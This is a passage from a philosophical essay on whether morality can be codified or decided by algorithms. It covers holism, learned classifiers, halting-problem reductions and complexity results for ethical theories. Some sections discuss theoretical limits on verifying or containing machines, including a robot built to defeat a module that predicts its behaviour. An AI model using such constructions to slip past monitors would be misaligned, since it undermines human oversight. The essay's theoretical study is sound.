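|---|---|
| Dinner with friends who enjoy jokes | counts in favour of making it |
| The same dinner, but the joke insults a guest | does not count |
| A meeting that has become needlessly gloomy | counts strongly in favour |
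| Next to a baby who has just fallen asleep | counts against, because people will laugh |

In Dancy's terms, the friendly audience *enables* the reason, the insult *defeats* it, and the gloom *intensifies* it. A contributory principle such as "it always counts in favour of a remark that it is funny" gives the wrong result for the second and fourth rows.

A program could still get every row right:

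1. If laughter would do harm, subtract one point.
2. Otherwise, if the remark is offensive or nobody would enjoy it, add nothing.
3. Otherwise, add two points if the mood is needlessly gloomy and one point if it is not.

These instructions are finite and mechanical, but they let the effect of funniness vary with the context, as holism requires. So holism does not imply that morality cannot be codified. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, make the same general point. They note that Kant arguably treats happiness as a reason for acting only when its pursuit is consistent with the moral law.

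Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that fit all the cases would be "cosmic accidents". That might trouble a philosopher who wants principles to explain why acts are right, but a programmer only needs the rule to give the right verdicts.

The programmer's difficulty is that someone can always suggest another row. For example, the baby may have to wake up for medicine, so laughter would do no harm. The program can handle that case if a person enters whether there is harm, but then the person is making the judgement. If the program has to work out what counts as harm, it needs more rules, and holism does not settle whether the additions would ever end.

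MedEthEx, the program that learned from four cases of patients refusing treatment, cannot represent a consideration that counts for an option in one case and against it in another. Every condition in its rule requires a lead of "at least" some amount on a duty, so a bigger lead can never count against an option. Whoever enters the scores has to notice when a consideration changes in this way and allow for it.

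### Correcting a misapplied rule

People can misapply even a rule that covers the right cases. *Sensibility in applied ethics* (2017) builds on the work of the philosopher Julius Moravcsik to argue that correcting such mistakes requires a sensibility that no set of rules contains.

In one of its examples, a girl of about ten uses a calculator to work out the cost of a carpet, as an adult has shown her. She puts a decimal point in the wrong place and gets a price that is far too high, but she does not notice because she has no experience of what such numbers mean. In another example, soldiers at a checkpoint over-interpret their orders and throw documents at the feet of civilians they are supposed to protect. The article argues that further orders would not be enough, and that the soldiers need training that makes them aware of what they are doing and what the checkpoint is for.

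A programmer could add a rule that rejects any carpet price above £200 per square metre. That might catch the girl's mistake, but it would also reject the correct price of a valuable antique rug. An exception for antiques would need its own check, and so on. The article is therefore right that a list of rules cannot guarantee its own correct use. But human sensibility has no such guarantee either. An experienced buyer can misjudge a rug, and experienced officials can become used to cruelty. The argument also doesn't show that sensibility is beyond computation, since a program might learn from thousands of past prices which ones look suspicious.

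In the article's example of medical training, students learn only from an expert system that is right in 80% of cases. They end up no better than the system, and the knowledge needed for the other 20% disappears. This is a good reason to keep training people on real cases, whether or not a better program is possible.

### What learners must be tracking

Generalists also have an argument from learning. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. On learning that many more people died as a result, the person returns to the first judgement. Each change of mind follows a change in the factual description of the act.

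People learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this is possible only if right acts share a pattern that someone could, in principle, describe without moral words. Without such a pattern, they argue, no number of examples would help a child judge the next case.

They argue against the thesis that morality is *shapeless*, meaning that the acts a moral word applies to share no natural feature. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), which offers a limited defence of that thesis, traces their objection to the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. A particularist can accept the platitude and reply that only someone who already understands kindness can see the similarity among kind acts.

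Most people on both sides agree that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. So a rule of a sort must exist, namely a table that lists every possible situation in full detail with its verdict. Neither side counts this table as a moral principle, because it includes irrelevant details and explains nothing. If there are infinitely many situations, nobody could store it either. The argument from learning is supposed to show that a more compact rule exists.

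Moral judgement probably has a finite basis, but this is a weaker result than generalists need. A person with a finite brain and a finite education can judge new cases, so something finite in that person must produce the judgements. People may not be able to put it into words, though, and it may not work in every possible case, because a wide-ranging skill can still fail in completely new circumstances. If brains work by computation, the argument supports the existence of an algorithm for *what people would judge*, which may differ from one for what is right.

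### Principles with exceptions

McKeever and Ridge argue that moral knowledge requires that only a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and that a finite number of other factors can enable or defeat them in regular ways. They conclude that anyone wise enough to judge reliably in every new situation must have at least an implicit grasp of principles without exceptions. Critics object that this assumes more wisdom than people need, and perhaps more than anyone has.

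Other arguments concern the benefits of using principles. The philosopher Brad Hooker argues that people who share principles can predict each other's behaviour, which makes it easier to cooperate. McKeever and Ridge add that principles can reduce *special pleading*, in which people unconsciously bend moral judgements in their own favour. Someone who adopted a principle before their own interests were at stake may find it harder to make an exception for themselves. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as possible, at the case itself. That seems less reliable, because the person looking still has the same interests. But particularists fairly object that people who rely on principles may force a complicated situation into a familiar category.

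Principles can be more flexible than this complaint suggests. Richard Holton proposes that "lying is wrong" has a hidden clause: if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong. "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. Margaret Little and Mark Lance suggest instead that lying is wrong in normal conditions, which exclude games where deception is part of the fun.

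Holton's clause resembles the closed-world assumption in Olson's logic, which treats a statement as false if nobody can prove it. If the list of superseding principles is finite and a program can check each one against the facts, the program can establish that none applies. But Holton also suggests that no finite set of principles explains every moral truth. If the program had to check an endless list, whether an exception applies might be only semi-decidable, and the program might never confirm that none does.

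### Three claims about codification

Someone who claims that morality cannot be codified might mean any of the following:

- **No short list:** no list of principles brief enough for a person to learn gives the right verdict in every case.
- **No finite rule:** no finite statement, however long, gives the right verdict in every case.
- **No algorithm:** no step-by-step procedure returns the right verdict in every case.

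McDowell's prediction that every code will meet awkward cases and Dancy's examples make it plausible that no short list of rules is enough. Showing that no finite rule exists takes much more. Selim Berker argues that particularists are nevertheless committed to something close to this stronger claim, because they deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine into an overall verdict. He objects that this denial makes it unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of an act.

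The claims are also logically different. An algorithm is a finite set of instructions, so if there is no finite rule of any kind, there is no algorithm. But a finite rule doesn't guarantee an algorithm for applying it. For example, no algorithm can correctly apply the rule "Never start a program that will run for ever" to every program. Nor does the absence of a short list of rules rule out an algorithm, because an algorithm can be far too long for anyone to learn.

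Trained *classifiers* show how this can happen. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "wrong" and "not wrong". Its programmers collect examples that people have labelled, instead of writing the sorting rules themselves, and a training program adjusts a large set of stored numbers until the outputs match most of the labels. To classify a new case, the program turns the description into numbers, combines them with the stored ones by arithmetic, and picks the category with the highest score, in a calculation that always ends.

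GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training. It can act as a classifier if someone asks it for a one-word verdict. A person with enough paper and time could do the arithmetic by hand, but would not find a list of moral principles among the numbers. A classifier can therefore compute verdicts that nobody knows how to derive from stated principles. It is a decision procedure for ethics only if those verdicts are correct.

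Particularists can accept all this. McDowell denies that anyone can state a principle from which good judgements follow, and 175 billion numbers are not a principle in his sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares knowing how cruelty matters with knowing how to use the word "and", an analogy that favours learned programs. A competent speaker can handle "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and a parent's "And what do you think you are doing?" without relying on a single core meaning. Language models also use "and" correctly in such sentences, although nobody gave them a definition that covers every use. If moral competence resembles this skill, a machine might learn it from examples.

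*Moral indefinability* is the view that no ethical theory can deal acceptably with every dilemma while remaining simple, precise and free of arbitrary choices. Our moral reactions developed under many pressures that sometimes conflicted, so principles based on them may give inconsistent answers to unfamiliar problems.

Most people think that killing a child is terrible and that choosing not to have one is fine. Many also think that human extinction would be terrible even if it happened because everyone chose not to have children. A theory could fit all these judgements by using one principle for small numbers of people and another for large numbers. But it would need a threshold, and nobody could give a good reason for setting it at a million people rather than a million and one. A program could apply the threshold with a single line of code, but people just below it could reasonably ask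 why the other principle did not apply to them.

### From Delphi to written principles

Delphi, released in 2021 by the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, was an early attempt to learn moral verdicts on a large scale. Users typed a short description of an act and received a short verdict. One verdict was that genocide is acceptable if it makes everyone happy.

Holism suggests one explanation for Delphi's answer about genocide. Making everyone happy counts in favour of most everyday acts, such as bringing a cake to work. Delphi may have learned to approve of acts described that way without learning when the description no longer counts in their favour. The program is now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose language models can answer the same kind of question without special training.

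Developers can also give a language model written principles to apply. This makes part of the system readable, but it does not turn the judgement itself into principles. Onora O'Neill's example is the principle that teachers must set work appropriate to their students' abilities, which does not specify how difficult is too difficult. If a language model applies this principle to a class of twelve-year-olds, its answer depends partly on the principle and partly on whatever the model has learned about children and homework. The whole system is still an algorithm, but reading the principle is not enough to predict the system's verdicts.

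Seo and Thorson describe GPT-3 as *rule-governed* but not *rule-following*. It obeys physical and mathematical laws, as a falling rock obeys gravity, but it learned from a fixed body of text rather than as a member of a community that could question and correct it. This description fits newer models less well, because developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers. But communities keep revising their moral rules after training ends, so a model can still become outdated.

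Wittgenstein's pupil also illustrates a limit of testing. A model's answers may match people's on every test case and then differ on the next one, because many different rules fit the same finite set of answers.

### Agreement is not correctness

A model that agreed with people in every case would predict their verdicts, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

A classifier's agreement with people can differ from its accuracy. Suppose people answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions correctly. A classifier that matches their answers on all 100 also gets only 90 right. A classifier that gets all 100 right agrees with people on only 90, so a test of agreement would rank it lower. A third classifier might also agree with people on 90 questions but differ from them on 10 that they answered correctly. It would get only 80 right, yet have the same agreement score as the classifier that got every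 question right.

Better sampling would not solve this problem. Seo and Thorson imagine an AI that helps a company hire staff and learns from the company's previous successful applicants. If the company used to favour people who went to the same schools as the chief executive, the AI will learn to do the same. A larger and more accurate sample of past decisions would only teach it the unfair preference more precisely.

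Outside ethics, simple rules have often done better than experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research comparing the two and suggests using this research to assess whether moral principles distort judgement. The comparison is easiest when a later event shows which was right. If a rule and a doctor give different predictions about whether a patient will recover, researchers can wait and see. No later event shows in the same way whether breaking a promise was justified. We may learn that breaking it saved a life, but people still have to judge how much that matters.

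We could try to choose better judges. On McDowell's account, the training labels should come from virtuous people, who see what each situation requires. But we would need a way to recognise them, and if we choose people because they give the right verdicts, we must already know which verdicts are right. Rawls avoided that circle by choosing his competent judges for their personal qualities instead of their verdicts. His approach is more promising, but people with those qualities can still share a mistake.

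Agreement between machines and people could rise even if the machines' judgement did not improve. Seo and Thorson point out that AIs taking part in moral discussion with people could reason much faster than people and exist in many cheap copies. They might come to dominate the discussion, and people's moral language could shift towards theirs. A test would then find closer agreement because people's verdicts had moved towards the machines'.

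## Are there moral questions that no algorithm can decide?

Even if everyone accepted the same correct moral principle and knew every relevant fact, a program might be unable to apply the principle in every case. One example is the rule against starting a program that will run forever, as the short proof below shows.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish. Suppose someone has a program called Checker that always answers this question correctly. We can then write another program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and follows these instructions:

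1. Ask Checker whether that program would finish if its input were its own text.
2. If Checker answers yes, loop for ever.
3. If Checker answers no, stop.

Now we give Contrary its own text as input. Contrary loops for ever if Checker outputs that it will finish, and stops if Checker outputs that it will run for ever. Checker is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Many programs are still easy to predict. One that runs a fixed list of additions and never repeats a step will finish. The proof only rules out a single method that works for all programs.

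In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. *Rice's theorem* covers any property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose we had a detector that could determine whether any given chatbot would ever print a certain insult. To find out whether a program P finishes, we could write a chatbot that silently runs P and then prints the insult. This chatbot prints the insult if and only if P finishes, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Logicians call this kind of argument a *reduction*.

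### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, apply a reduction to a moral choice. They start with variants of the trolley problem in which the agent lacks information. In one, a villain is pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and the agent can stop her only by shooting her. The agent does not know that the lever has rusted solid, so the shot would injure her needlessly. The available information does not determine the right choice for a person or a machine.

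In their last case, the agent has all the information. The same villain, who says she has reformed, delivers new software for controlling the switch, along with its source code. A robot must decide whether to detain her. It should keep her in custody if the software would ever send a train onto a track that is closed for repairs, and otherwise let her go free and install it.

Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm makes the right choice for every piece of software. Take any program B and any input y for it. The engineer could write switch software that works like this:

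1. Count the signals received so far, and call the number n.
2. Run B on y for n steps.
3. If B has finished by then, send the train onto the closed track. Otherwise, keep it on the safe track.

If B finishes after a million steps, a sequence of a million signals will endanger the workers, but if B never finishes, no sequence will. So a robot that could judge all such software could solve the halting problem. The proof still works if the engineer truthfully promises that her software is fast, because the software itself always responds and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of signals.

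The robot could try every possible sequence of signals in turn, and if the software is dangerous, it would eventually find a sequence that proves it. But if the software is safe, the search never ends, and an innocent engineer stays in custody forever.

The theorem shows only that no robot is right about every engineer. It is a result about all possible software, although the paper's abstract presents it as a single situation in which a robot cannot tell which choice is better.

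The principle in this case is also easy to apply once we know whether the software is safe. The moral question is undecidable because the question about the software is. Any criterion that makes an act's rightness depend on all its consequences is undecidable for the same reason, if those consequences can include whatever a computer program eventually does.

A principle based on evidence would avoid the problem. The robot could release the engineer after two days unless it had found a dangerous sequence. That rule is decidable, although it will sometimes free a guilty person. The robot could also release her and refuse to install the software, an option that Englert and colleagues leave out.

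### Robots that always act in time

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, explain why Rice's theorem doesn't directly rule out verifying whether robots obey the law. The theorem covers programs that may never produce an output, whereas a robot repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and always acts within a finite time. A checker for such robots alone would have an easier task than a checker for all programs.

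They prove that the task is still impossible if the robots have unlimited memory. The proof starts with a robot that always obeys the law and a modified version that sometimes breaks it. The lawful robot is then made to run 100 steps of an arbitrary computation during each cycle, and to switch to the modified version if the computation ever finishes. Every cycle still ends on time, but the robot always obeys the law only if the computation never finishes.

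This robot may have to store more and more data as it computes, which no real robot can do. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore give another proof for robots with limited memory, about a module that predicts whether the message one robot is about to send another will be ethical. Suppose the second robot faces a trolley problem, and the observer using the module thinks that "go left" is ethical advice and "go right" is not.

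They design a robot, A, to defeat the module. Before A advises another robot, it asks the module what a robot of that type would say in A's place. A says "go right" if the module predicts ethical advice and "go left" if it predicts unethical advice. When the other robot is also of type A, the module's prediction is about A's own type, so A's advice is the opposite of what the module predicted.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that no such module can always be right, "algorithmic or otherwise". But their proof assumes that the robots can consult the module too. An observer with a separate computer could copy A's planning program, run it on the same data and read the message. This always works if every planning step ends. A could not predict itself this way, because it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, without end. It would never finish planning, so it would not count as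 a robot in their model.

The proof therefore shows that robots cannot all have access to a perfect predictor of their own behaviour, but it leaves open whether an outside observer can predict a single message. The proof about unlimited memory still applies to the harder problem of predicting whether a robot will obey the law *for ever*.

### Why the way a machine computes can matter

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that computability theory makes it impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is safely contained. Fox (2024) replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not in general settle such questions.

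Fox defines a *trait* as any set of programs. A trait is *semantic* if programs with the same input–output behaviour either all have it or all lack it, and *syntactic* otherwise. For example, "sometimes prints an insult" is semantic, while "is 12 lines long" is syntactic because a longer program can produce the same outputs. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, so it doesn't apply to whether a program is 12 lines long, which anyone can decide by counting.

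A syntactic trait can still be undecidable. One example is "has an even number of lines and sometimes prints an insult". We could use a detector for this trait to find insults in any program, by adding a blank line whenever the number of lines was odd. Fox proves a general result about traits that include at least one program together with all its equivalents. If such a trait also includes some programs without all their equivalents, but only finitely many, it is undecidable. If it were decidable, we could list those exceptions and decide the semantic trait that remained.

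Fox suggests that being moral is a syntactic trait because it depends partly on a program's speed. An automated bus carrying 20 schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. If the program takes too long, the bus goes off the cliff. A program this slow in almost every emergency would not be moral, even if its answers were excellent. Fox therefore conjectures that moral machines must work within some time limit. If so, a fast program could be moral while a slow one with the same outputs was not, and Rice's theorem would not apply.

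Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but does not claim to have shown that morality is decidable. The conjecture is unproved, and even if it is true, the switch software gives a reason to expect undecidability. All versions of that software meet a time limit, yet no algorithm can decide which of them are safe. Suppose a machine is moral if and only if it meets that limit and never sends a train towards the workers. This property is syntactic, because a copy of a safe program that ran too slowly would lack it, but deciding it would still solve the halting problem. The time limit lets us check any single response, but there are infinitely many possible inputs. Fox does not discuss this construction.

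### The drone and the human shields

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) draws a stronger conclusion about machines that learn moral principles from data. Its argument starts from the yes-or-no question of whether an action has a certain moral property and is consistent with all the agent's earlier moral commitments.

In Passamonti's example, a military drone has learned three commitments: destroy military targets, especially aircraft; minimise collateral damage; and respect international law. After it decides to bomb an airbase, civilians gather there, apparently as human shields. The drone must then decide whether to abort. If its calculation never finishes, it will go ahead with the bombing.

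Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a new decision. The halting problem is supposed to make this machine impossible. Passamonti concludes that the drone cannot be a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to make new decisions in all circumstances.

The halting problem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but the drone runs one particular program, so it doesn't follow that no checker could predict this drone. To prove that, Passamonti would have to show that the drone's moral question can encode any computation, as Englert and colleagues do for the switch software. The essay contains no such reduction.

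The drone might still decide every time, even if nobody could predict whether it would. Its designers could ensure this by having it abort unless it approved the strike again within two seconds. That rule might sometimes be wrong, but the drone would always follow it. Passamonti also extends the conclusion to neural networks, although many classifiers always finish running.

The essay concedes that some of the drone's decisions may be computable, and that the argument may not apply in the same way to machines with hand-written rules. But the halting problem applies to programs whether their rules are learned or hand-written. The difference is that learned rules are usually harder to inspect, which is a practical difficulty and not a consequence of Turing's theorem.

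### Contrived cases, human judges and checkable software

Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the example of switch software secretly simulating another program is artificial, and they leave open how often such cases would arise in practice. It is hard even to define "most programs", because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion that are hard to judge can depend on how we encode them.

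The general question of whether software will ever do something forbidden arises in practice. Englert and colleagues mention computer viruses that act only on certain dates, and German government spyware that contained code whose use would have been unconstitutional. A malicious engineer has a reason to choose software that the inspector cannot judge, so the worst case matters more when someone is trying to defeat a test than when cases arise by chance.

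The limit probably applies to people too. Fox argues that contemporary physics gives no reason to think that any physical process, including an intelligent machine, can compute more than an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory. If that is true of brains, no human guard could correctly judge every possible piece of switch software. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about human guards, so their theorem is no reason to prefer a person to a robot.

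A program can answer "don't know", just as a person can. It could test the switch software for an hour and then answer "dangerous", "safe" or "don't know". Such a program need never be wrong, but the theorem implies that to avoid ever being wrong it must sometimes answer "don't know".

Undecidability also disappears when the possibilities are finite. If the switch can receive at most 40 signals before someone resets it, there are finitely many sequences, and the robot can try them all. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can be in only finitely many states. If a program on it returns to an earlier state without receiving new input, it will repeat forever, so an observer who records every state can eventually tell whether it finishes. Both methods are decision procedures, though they may take far too long to be useful.

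Inspectors can also refuse software that nobody has shown to be safe. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a precise specification and a proof that the software meets it, which a program such as Isabelle can check. Checking a finished proof is decidable even when finding one is not. Fox, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, similarly argues that people do not have to work out how to control an arbitrary machine, because they can choose which machines to build.

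This is the best of the replies, although some safe software will have no proof at all. If every safe program had one, an inspector could alternate between searching for a proof and searching for a dangerous sequence of signals, and the question would be decidable after all. Inspectors who require proofs must therefore reject some safe software, which is reasonable for a railway. The specification can also be wrong, as Singh's definition of a well-formed maxim seems to be, and inspectors would not learn this from the proof.

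Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann similarly suggest restricting either the programs or the properties that people want to verify. Restricting programs is the more promising idea. For properties, they recommend rules that leave no room for alternative opinions, such as always putting a vehicle's passengers first. But a robot could disobey such a rule, so an observer would still have to find out whether it does.

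Englert and colleagues worry that governments might use the theorem to excuse war crimes by autonomous weapons as unavoidable errors. The theorem would be a poor excuse, because nobody has to deploy a weapon whose software lacks a proof.

### Why condemning a maxim is easier than clearing it

The robot at the railway could confirm that software was dangerous but not always that it was safe. Universalisation tests have the same problem if, like Olson's, they permit a maxim when no contradiction follows from it. The following argument about decidability is not in Olson's paper.

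Olson's system contains all the rules of *first-order logic*, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some". A proof is a finite list of lines, and once someone has listed the preconditions of willing, a program can check whether each line follows from earlier ones. The program can therefore generate every possible list, shortest first, and check each one. If a contradiction follows, the program will eventually find a proof of it and reject the maxim, but otherwise the search will never end.

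In 1936, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary set of first-order premises leads to a contradiction. A method that finds every contradiction therefore cannot also confirm every case where there is none. One way to prove their result is to write a computer program's instructions as premises about each step of its operation. "The program finishes" then follows from the premises if and only if the program does finish.

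We can use the same method to make an innocent maxim hard to clear. Suppose Karli plans to go for a walk in order to relax, and the background premises are:

- **W1:** Everyone wills to relax.
- **W2:** A certain computer program works as follows. (A full description of its instructions follows.)
- **W3:** If that program ever finishes and everyone goes for a walk, nobody relaxes.

We can imagine that the program controls the town's sirens. If it finishes, Olson's rules lead to a contradiction:

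1. By W2, the program finishes.
2. Under the universal law, everyone who wills to relax goes for a walk. By W1, everyone goes for a walk.
3. By W3, nobody relaxes. Karli wills the universal law, so by R3 (willing something includes willing what it implies) she wills that she does not relax.
4. Acting on her maxim implies that she goes for a walk and that the walk causes her to relax. By R3, she therefore also wills that she relaxes.
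5. By R2, nobody wills both a thing and its opposite, so lines 3 and 4 contradict each other.

If the program never finishes, no contradiction follows, as shown by a situation in which everyone is alive, walking and relaxed, and wills exactly what is true. This is an odd account of willing, but it satisfies the premises and all of Olson's rules.

Karli's walk is therefore permissible if and only if the program never finishes. A method that could confirm every permissible maxim could also identify every program that never finishes, which no method can do. So impermissibility is semi-decidable, but permissibility is not. The search can also confirm obligations, because Olson defines an obligatory act as one whose omission is impermissible.

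A program can still show that many maxims pass the test. While it searches for a contradiction, it can also search for a small imaginary situation in which all the assumptions hold, as Nitpick did for Singh. Finding one proves that there is no contradiction. This works whenever the assumptions can hold in a situation with finitely many people and things.

Some assumptions can all be true together only if there are infinitely many people or things. Suppose everyone wants money, and everyone who wants money joins a pyramid scheme and recruits a new member. Suppose also that nobody can join twice and that nobody recruited the founder. In a town of ten people, the ten recruits would all have to be different, so one of them would be the founder, which contradicts the last assumption. The same contradiction arises with any finite number of people. With infinitely many, each person can recruit the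 next.

A first-order premise cannot express that the number of people is finite without setting a maximum, so no contradiction follows and the scheme passes the test. No finite situation can confirm this verdict, but a logician can establish it by the reasoning just given. The scheme would fail if we added the premise that there are at most ten billion people.

A limit of this kind also makes first-order logic decidable. If there are three people, "everyone walks" means that the first, second and third all walk, and "someone walks" means that at least one of them does. A program can then try every combination of true and false. In Olson's system, the rules for willing and causing would also have to remain decidable. Lindner and Bentzen's finite models avoid the problem in the same way.

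Another option is to restrict what the premises can say. First-order logic is decidable if every statement describes one individual at a time, as "Karli has travel money" does. But "Karli makes a promise to Jan" relates two people, and so do most moral claims. First-order logic is also decidable if formulas use at most two variables and no functions, which allows "everyone who needs money makes a false promise to someone". These results do not automatically cover a logic with extra operators such as "wills". The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that adding operators for necessity and possibility can make even the logic of statements about one individual at a time undecidable. Olson's system would therefore need its own proof of decidability under either restriction.

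A program could keep the full logic and stop searching after a fixed time, but its programmer would have to choose a verdict for unfinished cases. Under Olson's closed-world assumption, these cases would count as impermissible. Karli might then have to stay at home because nobody could prove that the siren program runs for ever. Counting unfinished cases as permissible would let her go for her walk, but it would also permit a murder if the program ran out of time before it found the contradiction.

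## How much computation would a decidable test need?

A procedure that is certain to finish can still take longer than anyone can wait. If a maxim involves at most three people, a program can test it by trying every combination of true and false for the statements about them, but each extra statement doubles the number of combinations. Thirty statements have about a billion combinations, and sixty have about a billion billion.

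*Complexity theory* studies how the number of steps a program takes grows with n, the size of the case. Steps are counted instead of seconds so that the results do not depend on the computer's speed. The table compares four rates of growth. The last, n!, is the number of orders in which someone can perform n actions.

| n | n² | 2ⁿ | n! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
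| 40 | 1,600 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 60 | 3,600 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁸¹ |

At a billion steps per second, 2⁴⁰ steps take about 18 minutes and 2⁶⁰ take about 37 years. If the work for n items grows like 2ⁿ, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

### One flood and four classes of question

Suppose a water board has n sluice gates and must decide during a flood which ones to open. Each gate can be open or shut, so there are 2ⁿ settings. If opening each gate did a fixed amount of good or harm regardless of the others, the board could decide on each gate separately, in n steps. But the water from one gate may flood a street only if another gate is shut. If the board can only look up the damage for one complete setting at a time, it has to look up all 2ⁿ to be sure of finding the best, because any setting it skipped might be better.

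A setting is much easier to check against a fixed list of simple prohibitions, such as "never open gates 3 and 8 together". Each prohibition takes one check, so a list of 400 takes 400 checks. Whether a setting violates the list is a question in *P*, the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can always answer in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call such questions *tractable*.

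A prohibition that refers to consequences can be much harder to check. One example is "never flood a street if you could have kept every street dry", where each street stays dry if at least one of three gates is in the right position. One street might stay dry if gate 2 is open, gate 5 is shut or gate 9 is open. To decide whether a flood broke the prohibition, the board has to know whether any setting of the gates would have kept every street dry. If someone proposes a setting, the board can quickly check it street by street. The question therefore belongs to *NP*, the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in a tractable number of steps.

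Finding the proof may take far longer. This question is *NP-complete*, meaning it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

Even when prohibitions are simple, finding a gate setting that breaks none of them may be hard, though checking a given setting is easy. If a prohibition can mention three gates, as in "never have gate 2 shut, gate 5 open and gate 9 shut together", finding such a setting is the same problem as keeping every street dry.

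The question gets even harder when other agents also make plans. Suppose a neighbouring board controls every second gate, and the two boards set their gates in turn. Our board wants to know whether it can keep every street dry whatever the neighbour does. A single setting no longer proves a "yes", because the board needs a response to every sequence of moves the neighbour could make. This question is among the hardest in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a program can answer using memory within a fixed power of n, however many steps it takes. It is in PSPACE because a program can follow one sequence of moves at a time and reuse the same memory for the next.

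If players can undo their moves without limit, the question may be among the hardest in *EXPTIME*, where the number of steps can grow like 2 raised to a fixed power of n. In the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, each class is contained in the next. Mathematicians have proved that the hardest questions in EXPTIME are outside P, so they have no fast method even if P = NP.

### Three theories as computational problems

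*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, preprint 2023, journal version 2024) applies these classes to three families of ethical theory. It models consequentialism as predicting and comparing outcomes, deontology (ethics based on duties and rules) as following rules, and virtue ethics as learning from experience. It mainly considers exact answers in the worst case, and it assumes that P ≠ NP and that the morally relevant values are already expressed as numbers.

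Stenseke counts the steps for a few simple problems, giving a consequentialist an "oracle" that returns the value of any plan in one step. Finding the best of n single actions takes n queries, and finding the best plan of at most two actions takes n(n + 1)/2. Finding the best plan of any length takes 2ⁿ − 1, leaving out the plan of doing nothing. If the order of the actions matters, four actions make 64 plans instead of 15.

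His illustration is a salad bar where ingredients that taste good separately may taste terrible together. At one salad per second, imagining every combination of 30 ingredients takes 34 years. (He also writes that 60 ingredients would take 37 billion years at a billion salads per second, but that is the time at one per second. The correct figure is 37 years.)

He takes most of the harder results from other researchers. Without an oracle, the consequentialist has to estimate what will happen. One common tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which events influence which, with a probability for each influence. Calculating a probability in an arbitrary network, whether exactly or approximately, is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If the agent can observe only part of its situation, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of decisions and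 undecidable for an unlimited number.

For deontology, Stenseke analyses the golden rule. Checking 10 actions against 20 of the agent's own preferences takes 200 comparisons, and checking them against 20 preferences for each of 50 other people takes 10,000. A computer can do this easily if it knows everyone's preferences.

The computation becomes harder when people choose their actions by predicting each other. Suppose an agent considers four models of other people at each of four levels of "what I think you think I think". It then has to solve 4⁴ = 256 planning problems, each of the PSPACE-complete kind. Another approach is to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Finding the one with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. Outside signals such as traffic lights can help, because a program can often quickly find some stable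 set of recommendations for everyone to follow, but finding the best set usually remains NP-hard.

For virtue ethics, Stenseke considers only the ability to learn, which he regards as one necessary part of virtue. A standard formula gives the number of examples a learner needs:

N = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

Suppose a learner has H candidate rules for recognising courage, one of which is right. If it picks a rule that fits all of (1/ε) ln(H/δ) examples, the chance that the rule's error rate exceeds ε is at most δ, provided new cases come from the same source as the examples. With a million candidate rules, 369 examples, or 20 × ln(100,000,000), are enough to be 99% sure of an error rate of at most 5%. For some kinds of rule, though, finding one that fits all the examples is NP-hard.

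Stenseke's conclusion that "perfect moral machines are impossible" goes further than his results. They support only the claim that, if P ≠ NP, no program can quickly find the exact answer in every case of these general problems. A machine that controls one town's gates meets only a tiny fraction of those cases. A theory that requires only a permissible act, not the best one, may also be easier to apply. Stenseke replies correctly that someone would have to justify the threshold for "permissible", but that is a moral task and does not make the computation harder.

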